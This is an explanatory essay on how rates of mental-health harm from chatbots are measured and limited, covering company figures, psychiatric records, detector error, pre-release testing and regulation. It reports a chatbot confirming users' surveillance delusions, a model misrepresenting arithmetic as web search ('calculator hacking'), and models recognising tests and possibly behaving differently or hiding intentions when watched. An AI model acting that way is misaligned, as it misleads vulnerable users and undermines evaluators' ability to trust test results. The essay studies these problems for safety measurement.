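The best-known figures for a chatbot come from its maker, OpenAI. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many people show certain signs while using ChatGPT.

| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07%, about 1 in 1,400 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |
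| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15%, about 1 in 670 | 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15%, about 1 in 670 | 0.03%, about 1 in 3,300 |

Some people belong in more than one row. The suicide figures use two definitions. The share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

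On the scale used for drug reactions, 0.07% would be "rare" and 0.15% "uncommon", so both fall between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts these shares into 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

However, OpenAI counts everyone who shows a sign, whatever caused it, so these are not rates of adverse reactions. Someone who is already suicidal may tell ChatGPT so, and that person counts towards the 0.15% whether the chatbot makes things worse, persuades them to call a helpline, or has no effect. The share could even rise because ChatGPT got better at helping people in distress and more of them turned to it.

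To find the excess risk, researchers would have to compare ChatGPT users with similar people who don't use it. OpenAI's measure has no background rate because it is based on signs of suicidal planning in ChatGPT conversations, which non-users don't have. Researchers would need an outcome they can record in both groups, such as a suicide attempt or a psychiatric admission. These also count as serious events by the standard used for drugs, whereas a worrying message may not.

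The share of users who show signs of suicidal planning over a year can't be worked out from the weekly share alone. With a weekly share of 0.15%, the yearly share could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people show signs every week, to 7.8%, or about 1 in 13, if different people do each week.

OpenAI also estimates how often ChatGPT's own replies fall short, which is closer to measuring a fault in the product. In a set of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new version of its GPT-5 model complied with the company's standards 91% of the time. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong, so multiplying the 9% failure rate by 0.15% would not show that about 1 in 7,400 weekly users receives a bad reply during a suicidal crisis.

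The measured rate of bad replies depends partly on who does the rating, because experts don't always agree on which replies are bad. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies as desirable or undesirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

### Conversations that may distort a user's beliefs

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, came closer to measuring the chatbot's own contribution. The researchers studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week of December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment, when a conversation gives someone false beliefs, or leads them to make judgements or take actions that don't reflect their own values.

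A small AI model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest for three kinds of potential harm, on a scale from none to severe. For harm to users' beliefs, "severe" meant that the chatbot had confirmed a delusion or made up information. In one group of conversations, Claude repeatedly told users that they were under surveillance, with words such as "CONFIRMED", and treated technical glitches as proof.

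Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was less common, but each type appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. In these cases the chatbot acted as a moral authority, or the user handed it one personal decision after another.

Potential for harm is not harm, so the researchers also looked for signs that it had occurred.

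| What the conversation showed | Share of conversations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The user had adopted a false belief | 0.048%, about 1 in 2,100 | 0.045% to 0.052% |
| The user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, about 1 in 5,600 | 0.016% to 0.021% |
| The user had made a value judgement that was not their own | none found | |

Some of these people had ended relationships or lost money. Others had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it. Such harms can be grave, but few would count as serious under the definition used for drugs, which requires an outcome such as a hospital stay or lasting disability.

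Sharma and colleagues think their estimates of actual harm are probably too low, because many people would not have returned to the chat to describe what happened. That is plausible, but it assumes that the model rarely flagged harm where there was none. Some users may also have held the false belief before talking to Claude, or might have come to it anyway, and the study has no comparison group to show how often.

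The average also combines groups with very different risks, as it does for the multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which accounts for about 40% of use. If many more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would fall even if conversations about relationships remained just as risky.

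The rate may also have changed over time. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, the share with at least moderate potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether newer models caused the increase, because the people who rate conversations may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

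### False alarms and missed cases

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of conversations, so both companies rely on automatic detectors. Even a very accurate detector can overstate the rate of a rare event. Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, and a detector catches every harmful conversation but also flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. In a million conversations, it would flag all 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. Counting the flags would give a rate of about 1 in 900 instead of 1 in 10,000.

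If *p* is the true rate, *s* the share of harmful conversations that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless ones that it flags, then the share it flags overall is

*q* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

which gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

This correction recovers the true rate in the example only if we know the false-alarm rate, *f*, precisely. An estimate of *f* that is 10% too high gives a rate of almost zero, and one that is 10% too low gives 1 in 5,000, twice the true rate. Measuring *f* to within 10% would take about 400 false alarms, so someone would have to check about 400,000 harmless conversations.

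Checking a sample of the flagged conversations takes much less work. If reviewers read 1,000 of them, they should find about 91 real cases, enough to put the rate between about 1 in 12,400 and 1 in 8,400. However, they would not learn how many cases the detector missed. Even if they read 30,000 unflagged conversations and found no harm, the upper bound on the rate of missed cases would still be 1 in 10,000, as large as the rate they were trying to measure. Reading that many private conversations would also intrude considerably on users' privacy.

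OpenAI acknowledges the problem of false alarms, and compares it to testing for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. It says it must tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but its post does not give a false-alarm rate. If its detector wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 users each week, false alarms would account for 0.05 percentage points of the 0.07% of users reported to show signs of psychosis or mania, and the true share would be about 1 in 5,000. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can greatly affect its numbers, and that the estimates may change substantially.

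Sharma and colleagues tested their models against human ratings. The first model kept almost 90% of the conversations with at least moderate signs of risk, so the loss at that stage was probably small. The second came within one level of the human rating in more than 95% of cases, but a model that rates a moderate conversation as severe is still within one level. If 1% of all conversations were moderate and the model rated one in twenty of those as severe, this alone would add 0.05% to the severe category, most of the 0.076% they measured. The narrow intervals in their results account only for chance, and the researchers say that their method does not give precise estimates.

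These errors matter less when a company compares two versions of a chatbot. Suppose it gives an update to a random half of its users, and the update lowers the true rate of harmful conversations from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. If the detector also raises 10 false alarms per 10,000 conversations in both groups, it will flag about 12 per 10,000 without the update and 11 with it. The difference of 1 in 10,000 is still correct, but the update appears to have removed only a twelfth of the harm instead of half.

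Detecting such a difference takes about 1.8 million conversations in each group, compared with about 235,000 if the detector raised no false alarms. No drug trial could be that large, but a popular chatbot probably has that many conversations every day. The company would still need to check that the update had not changed the detector's error rate, for example by making the chatbot's replies longer. It also could not tell from this comparison whether either version was safer than having no chatbot.

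### Psychiatric records in Denmark

Medical records can show what happens to people outside the chat. A team led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients of the psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the records ran from September 2022 to June 2025 and contained more than ten million notes. The team searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers independently read all 181 notes and settled disagreements by discussion.

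The researchers judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. It seemed to have worsened delusions in 11 cases. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders, for example when patients used a chatbot to count calories obsessively. The researchers also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

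Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives about 1 in 1,400, which coincidentally matches OpenAI's figure for signs of psychosis or mania. The Danish figure isn't a rate of harm among chatbot users, because the 54,000 include patients who never used a chatbot. Dividing by the 126 patients whose notes mention chatbots gives almost 1 in 3, which is probably far too high, since staff are more likely to mention a chatbot when it seems to be causing trouble.

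Nobody knows how many of the Danish patients used chatbots, so the rate of harm among users can only be estimated. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of patients seeking psychotherapy in Germany, cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents used chatbots for their mental health, but notes that there are hardly any such estimates for patients. If a quarter to a half of the Danish patients did so, the 38 cases would mean a rate of between 1 in 360 and 1 in 710 users. But Petrova points out that staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. If they recorded only a tenth of the harmful cases, the rate would be between 1 in 36 and 1 in 71.

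Some of the 38 patients might have become just as ill without a chatbot. Aarhus University's *New research* states that the study doesn't document a direct causal link. It also reports that cases appeared more often in the records over time, which Østergaard attributes partly to staff becoming more aware of the technology. He still thinks that the cases found are only a small part of the total, and that the evidence is strong enough to advise people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be careful.

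That advice is reasonable, because caution is a small burden for these patients and a chatbot that tends to agree with its user could well strengthen a delusion. But delusions and suicidal thoughts are common among psychiatric patients, so these 38 cases cannot by themselves show an excess, unlike the 23 cases of aplastic anaemia among users of the epilepsy drug felbamate.

Individual case histories have the same weakness. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose delusions a chatbot had supported, but the patient's doctors did not consider the chatbot the main cause of the psychosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that reports of "AI-associated psychosis" can suggest how harm might occur but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

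A cohort study could provide better evidence by comparing admissions among patients who use chatbots with those among similar patients who do not. If chatbots doubled a background risk of 1 in 1,000, as in the earlier heart attack example, researchers would need about 47,000 patients, half of them chatbot users, to detect the increase. The Danish records cover more people than that, so the study might have been large enough if staff had asked every patient about chatbot use.

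However, people may talk to a chatbot more *because* they are becoming ill. Someone in the early stages of mania might stay up all night writing to ChatGPT and go into hospital a week later, and a simple comparison would make the chatbot look like the cause. Researchers could reduce this problem by recording chatbot use well before the crisis and adjusting for how ill patients were at the time. South London and Maudsley, a British mental health service, plans to count mentions of chatbots in its anonymised records and examine possible links with psychosis. If its staff don't routinely ask about chatbot use either, it will be difficult to calculate a rate from the results.

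### What adverse event reports could add

Regulators learn about many rare drug reactions from spontaneous reports, and a similar system could collect reports about AI. According to a collection of harms linked to chatbots in Psychiatric Times (2025), there was no known systematic monitoring, and technology companies did not carefully track or openly report such harms.

Companies already have to report automated-driving crashes to NHTSA, including those with only minor damage. Each report includes the worst injury in the crash, whether airbags opened, and a description of what happened, but not the number of people hurt. A crash that seriously injures four people therefore looks the same as one that seriously injures one.

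A useful report about a chatbot would need different details. The doctors who described the case of manic psychosis suggest asking patients which models they use, how often, for what purpose, and how this affects their work and relationships. For others to judge the cause, a report would also need to include the patient's earlier illnesses and drug use, and whether the symptoms began after heavy chatbot use and eased when it stopped. The conversation would often be the best evidence, but *The Parallel Consultation* notes that some patients tell their doctor they use a chatbot without revealing what they discuss with it.

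The number of reports also depends on what counts as one incident. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) is a single entry in an international database of AI incidents, although the Danish study it covers describes 38 patients. The entry also states that chatbots directly led to worsening mental health, which is a stronger claim than the researchers made. The OECD says the entry does not represent its official views. Someone counting entries in the database would therefore record 38 uncertain incidents as one definite incident.

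Reports will miss some harms because users do not recognise them. In the Claude data, people who had apparently adopted a false belief gave a thumbs up more often than users in general. Somebody convinced that a chatbot has uncovered a conspiracy has no reason to report a fault. Relatives and doctors may notice, but only if they know about the conversations.

Even complete reports would give only the numerator of a rate. Suppose a regulator receives 200 reports of psychiatric admissions linked to one chatbot and 50 linked to another. If the first has 100 million users and the second has 5 million, the reported rates are 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 100,000, so the chatbot with fewer reports has a reported rate five times as high. Without the numbers of users, the regulator might investigate the wrong company.

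Growth in use can be just as misleading. Waymo (2026) had recorded just over 220 million driverless miles by the end of March, so its taxis drove about 50 million more in the following three months. When use grows that quickly, crashes can increase even while the crash rate falls. Outsiders can check Waymo's rate because the company publishes its mileage alongside its crashes. For chatbots, the equivalent would be the number of people using each version, how much they use it and for how long. The companies currently hold most of that information.

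## Testing an AI system against a rate limit before release

A company can measure harm among its users only after its system has harmed some of them. A limit would protect people better if developers had to show before release that a system met it. The simplest way to show this is to run many trials and check that none fails.

By the rule of three, 30,000 trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate. Few drug companies could enrol that many patients, but an AI developer can run 30,000 test conversations with a chatbot without putting anyone at risk. The result means little unless the trials are independent, they resemble real use, and whoever checks the replies can recognise a failure.

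A fairly safe system can fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. For a 90% chance, its rate has to be about 1 in 285,000. A developer can allow for some failures by running more trials, since one failure in 47,400 trials or two in 63,000 also gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000. The developer should set the number of trials in advance, because adding trials until the system passes makes passing too likely.

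### How far a driverless car would have to drive

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013. The table shows how far driverless cars would have to travel before their rates could be compared with these, and how long this would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

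| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than for human drivers, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| A rate 20% lower than for human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

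Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not show driverless cars were safe enough before they went on sale. They recommended adding simulations and pilot studies, and writing regulations that could change as evidence came in. Waymo's driverless taxis had covered almost 275 million miles by June 2026, but on public roads and with many versions of the software.

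*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's post to a mailing list on system safety, objects that this calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so the post suggests asking how much safe driving adds to the confidence they already have. For example, suppose the engineering evidence leaves a 90% chance that a car is ten times as safe as human drivers and a 10% chance that it is ten times as deadly. After 27.5 million miles without a death, a tenth of the distance in the table, the chance that the car is ten times as deadly falls from 10% to about 0.6%.

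If the aim is to rule out a car only twice as deadly as human drivers, the same miles reduce the 10% to about 6%. The researcher accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the answer depends heavily on one's initial confidence. His approach helps when the earlier evidence is good, as it may be for brakes and sensors, but chatbots have much less engineering evidence to start from.

### Why similar conversations count for less

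Developers often produce test conversations by writing a few hundred scenarios and running each one many times. A chatbot that handles one conversation in a scenario badly is more likely to handle the others badly too, so 100 conversations from one scenario provide less evidence than 100 from different scenarios.

Statisticians describe the similarity with a within-group correlation, ρ. It is 0 if one conversation's result gives no information about the others in its group, and 1 if they all have the same result. With *n* conversations in groups of *m*, the equivalent number of independent conversations is roughly

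*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

For 30,000 conversations in groups of 100 with a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 30,000 / 10.9, or about 2,750. If no conversation fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 900 instead of 1 in 10,000. The next table shows how the bound changes with the number of scenarios.

| Scenarios | Conversations in each | Equivalent independent conversations | Upper bound with no failures |
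|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 10 | about 15,800 | about 1 in 5,300 |
| 300 | 100 | about 2,750 | about 1 in 900 |
| 30 | 1,000 | about 300 | about 1 in 100 |

These figures are approximate because the formula describes the precision of an average, not what can be concluded from a count of zero. But they show that repeating the same scenarios soon adds little. With 300 scenarios and a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of conversations provides no more information than 3,000 independent ones.

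Testing the same cases and chatbots repeatedly can make a measured failure rate much less certain. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 15 chatbots on descriptions of 28 psychiatric emergencies. In 23 of 415 usable trials, or 5.5%, the chatbot did not recommend immediate care. If the trials were independent, the 95% interval would be about 3.7% to 8.2%. The paper's interval, which allows for the repeated cases and chatbots, is 1.8% to 15.9%, about what 50 independent trials would give.

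### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make trials resemble real use by basing them on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply, and another AI model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about what the model has done. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations to see whether the forecast was right.

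The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release, which may be accurate enough to tell a rate of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 1,000. For the newest version, GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by at least half.

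The largest error was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies (about 1 in 59,000), but the rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000 (about 1 in 2,800). Under a limit of 1 in 10,000, the model would have passed before release, but its rate after release would have been about 3.5 times the limit.

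Calculator hacking is not a serious harm, but an error this large could also affect the estimated rate of a dangerous behaviour. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the software that ran ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed the main suspected cause. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the two had matched perfectly.

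The method is also less useful for slow harms such as delusions, because the new model writes only one reply. Outsiders cannot use OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. An independent tester could use WildChat to roughly estimate a chatbot's failure rate, but probably not to tell whether the rate was just above or just below a limit.

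### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 1 million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to predict such failures from much smaller tests. A request that has never produced a dangerous answer may still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing one, and they use these small probabilities to estimate what will happen among many more requests. The method has five steps:

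1. Collect a set of test requests, for example 1,000, from the same source as the requests expected in real use.
2. Estimate each request's elicitation probability, *p*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Researchers can sample many answers and count the bad ones, or calculate how probable the model makes one particular bad answer.
3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*).
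4. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S* is the share of requests that score higher than ψ.
5. To forecast the worst of *n* requests, set *S* to 1/*n*, find ψ from the line, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually high or low values. For many distributions, the highest scores follow such a line closely. When they do, −ln *p* for the worst request shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In the invented example below, it shrinks by a third.

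| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the worst one | How we know |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | forecast |
| 1 million | 26% | forecast |

A developer that sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test requests would probably see no dangerous answers. But among a million requests, the worst one would produce a dangerous answer about one time in four.

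Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 requests for each. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings, 72% were that close, but the average error was about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have been far off. About a third of forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake.

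A rate limit concerns how often failures happen rather than how bad the worst request is. The same line can also forecast the share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds some level, such as 50%. In the tests with dangerous substances, those forecasts were off by a factor of about six or seven on average. If a forecast of 1 in 10,000 were off by a factor of six in either direction, the true share could be as high as about 1 in 1,700 or as low as 1 in 60,000. Such forecasts are too imprecise to enforce a limit, but a developer could still use them as a warning about a behaviour where a single failure would be unacceptable.

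The forecasts also assume that requests in real use come from the same source as the test requests. In the experiments, an AI model generated all the requests from a simple instruction for each substance. Real users are more varied, and someone determined to get dangerous instructions will reword the request after each refusal. The method also depends on ten requests to represent all the rare ones, and the researchers tested it only up to a thousandfold increase in requests. Forecasts for a chatbot that receives billions of requests would require extrapolating much further.

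Later work tries to improve the estimates. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses 30% of a set of 7,725 requests to forecast the risk from the rest. The set contains 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, so a random split probably puts versions of the same request in both parts, which makes forecasting easier than for new requests. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that deliberately searching for failures can reveal the worst ones but not how probable they are in ordinary use, and proposes a method meant to reveal both. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains the model so that its risk is easier to forecast. A predictable failure rate would help a regulator, but it could still be high.

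### Levy and Perl's certificate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a formal certificate modelled on aviation. In the first stage, a public authority sets a limit on the acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. In the second, the developer uses statistical tests to calculate an upper bound on the actual failure probability. The system passes only if this bound is no higher than the limit. The engineers who measure the risk therefore don't decide how much of it is acceptable, but the proposal includes no method for choosing the limit.

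Levy and Perl give the example of a camera system that brakes when it detects a pedestrian. They adopt the aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours and divide it among three hazards: glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in the sensor. They weight each hazard's failure rate by how often the car encounters that hazard.

The following invented figures show how this works with a limit of 1 in 10,000.

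| Hazard | Share of driving affected | Failure rate when present | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 100% | 4 in 100,000 | 4 in 100,000 |
| Glare | 2% | 1 in 500 | 4 in 100,000 |
| Scratched lens | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Total | | | 9 in 100,000 |

The system would narrowly pass, even though it fails 1 time in 100 when the lens is scratched. If scratched lenses were three times as common as the authority assumed, the total failure rate would be 11 in 100,000 and the system would not pass.

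To measure the failure rates, the developer takes images in which the system correctly detects a pedestrian and makes many slightly altered copies of each, for example with added glare. For every copy, the developer records the system's highest confidence in a wrong answer. If these values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the developer can calculate how often they would be high enough to cause a mistake. The developer then averages these rates across all the images and adds a margin for sampling error.

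With a bell curve, testers can estimate very small probabilities from few samples. Suppose a system's confidence in a wrong answer averages 0.2 across 1,000 altered copies, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the system fails when that confidence exceeds 0.5. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, which a normally distributed value exceeds about once in a billion times. But if a pattern of glare completely hid the pedestrian in 1 copy in a million, a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly miss it. The results would still fit a bell curve, and the true failure rate would be 1,000 times the estimate.

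The margin for sampling error causes the opposite problem. Levy and Perl calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which they acknowledge is very conservative. Keeping it to 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence takes ln 20 / (2 × 0.0001²), or about 150 million images, compared with 30,000 trials under the rule of three. Keeping it to 1 in a billion at 99% confidence takes more than 2 billion billion images, so the aviation limit in their example seems out of reach for this test. That limit is also per hour, so somebody would have to convert it to failures per altered image, which is what the test measures.

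The braking example is a proof of concept, so it provides no measured failure rate for a real car. Levy and Perl say that full validation would require a deployed system, an independently set limit and new tests after each software update.

The method suits language models less well than it suits cameras. When researchers changed random characters in a sentence to imitate typing errors, the confidence values often failed the check for a normal distribution, so the formal guarantee no longer applied. The estimates were still close. In one comparison, the method estimated that a model's output would stay stable 94.44% of the time, and the true figure was 94.61%. But that difference of 0.17 percentage points, or 17 in 10,000, is 17 times as large as a limit of 1 in 10,000.

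More importantly, giving stable answers to slightly altered messages is only a small part of chatbot safety. A chatbot can give the same answer however a message is spelled and still encourage the user's delusion every time. In a long conversation, each reply influences what the user writes next, so two conversations that begin with the same message can end very differently. An authority could define a range of glare for testing a camera, but I don't see how it could define a comparable range for everything a distressed person might say over several weeks.

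### Simulated psychiatric crises

Researchers can use invented users to test how chatbots respond to people in crisis. The failure rates in these tests are often high, but they depend on which crises the researchers chose, and they don't measure how often real users are harmed.

The 28 emergencies in the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues were among 112 cases, split equally across four levels of urgency. An AI model wrote the cases and a psychiatrist checked them. Another model turned each case into a message, typically of more than 500 words, that included all the facts needed to judge its urgency. In 763 of their 786 errors, the chatbots recommended more urgent care than necessary. In the other 23, they recommended care within 24 to 48 hours for emergencies that needed it immediately.

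A miss rate of 5.5% is about 1 in 18 emergencies. To turn it into a rate per conversation, we need to know what share of conversations involve a psychiatric emergency. If 1 in 1,000 did, and chatbots missed 5.5% of those emergencies, about 1 conversation in 18,000 would contain a missed emergency. If 1 in 100 did, it would be about 1 in 1,800. The first rate would meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 and the second would not, even though the chatbots performed equally well.

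The real miss rate could also be very different from 5.5%. People in crisis rarely set out all the relevant facts in one message, so a chatbot might have to ask questions first, but companies also add safeguards to their consumer products that Weilnhammer and colleagues did not test. A missed emergency does not always lead to a serious adverse event, because the person may still get help in time. The researchers did not measure what happened to patients or how people respond to a chatbot's advice.

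Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) tested longer conversations in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*. They began with 18 reported cases in which a chatbot seemed to have contributed to addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis or suicide. They varied the person's age, sex, income and circumstances to create 2,160 scenarios, and used an AI model to write the user's messages so that the crisis gradually got worse. They ran the scenarios with four models, producing 157,054 exchanges, and used another model, GPT-5-mini, to judge whether each reply made harm more or less likely.

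Of the replies judged, 37% made matters worse. GPT-5 improved the situation in about 87% of its replies, while Euryale, a model popular for role-playing, did so in about 26%. GPT-5 did worse when the signs were subtle. At the earliest stage of a crisis, 21% of its replies made matters worse, compared with 7% at the fourth stage. A developer could use this finding to improve how its model responds to early signs, before anyone reaches a crisis.

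The 37% is not the chance that a chatbot will make a real user's situation worse, because every scenario came from a case that ended badly. An AI model had also written all of the user's messages in advance, so the simulated person deteriorated even if the chatbot gave excellent advice. GPT-5-mini had access to the harmful outcome that each scenario was meant to lead to, which may have made its judgments of the replies harsher. And because all the scenarios came from 18 cases, the number of exchanges overstates the evidence. If results from the same case had a correlation of 0.1, the 157,054 exchanges would provide no more evidence than 180 independent ones.

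### When a model recognises a test

An AI model may recognise that it is in a test and behave better than it would with real users, whereas a patient's liver reacts to a drug in the same way inside and outside a trial. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own conversations into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as questions written in the style of an exam.

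In the worst case, a zero-failure test would be much less informative if the model can tell when it is being tested. If a model recognises 99% of test conversations and never misbehaves in those, only 300 of 30,000 trials provide any information about real use, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

The actual effect is probably smaller. A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested otherwise, or change its behaviour if it does. In tests designed to reveal deception or cheating, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1% to 27% of conversations, compared with about 1 in 5,600 in real use. Replaying real conversations brought rates of test recognition to within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. But written reasoning may not reveal everything that influences a model's behaviour, and a future model might hide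 its intentions better.

### Updates and changes in use

Any update to an AI model could make an earlier estimate wrong. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer versions of four chatbots and found that recognition of emergencies improved in two, stayed the same in one and fell by 3.6 percentage points in the fourth. Each chatbot was tested on 28 emergencies, so a fall of 3.6 points is one case, and the study was far too small to show whether an update had changed a rate near 1 in 10,000.

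Levy and Perl would therefore require a new certificate after every significant update or change in how people use the system. Repeating a 30,000-conversation test should be affordable for a chatbot, but the developer would need new conversations each time. If the developer fixed the failures from the last test and reused the same conversations, the model could pass while still failing in similar situations.

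Repeated testing also gives unsafe models more chances to pass. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. If a developer tests 14 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 51%. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring the developer to report every attempt, including failed ones.

An AI system's failure rate can change while a single version is in use. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the rate of a typical category of misbehaviour varied more during that time than it did from one version to the next. Some of this variation may come from changes in the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its models, and some from changes in what people ask. A test before release therefore can't guarantee that the rate will stay below a limit.

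Developers can catch some of these errors by releasing a model to a small group first and checking its replies. At GPT-5.4's actual rate of calculator hacking, 100,000 replies would have contained about 35 cases, compared with a forecast of fewer than two. Checking that many replies from a small release would have revealed the mistake before most users received the model.

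## Proposals and rules for AI harm thresholds

Governments and AI companies have adopted many thresholds for AI since 2024. Most concern what a system can do, how much computing power was used to train it, or how large a disaster would have to be to count. Very few limit how often harm may occur.

### The thresholds in force

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from their most advanced models would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that each company may define its thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk or by other factors. The promise therefore does not commit the companies to a numerical limit on risk.

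The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Status | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary, since May 2024 | A process, in which each company chooses its own thresholds |
| EU AI Act | Law, with duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | An amount of computing power above which extra duties apply, and a process |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way of complying with the Act | Capability levels that each company defines |
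| California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | A size of harm, and a process |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | A size of harm, and a process |
| Developers' own frameworks | Voluntary in origin | Mostly capabilities |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 basic calculations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. For "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, the Act requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable" but gives no number. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

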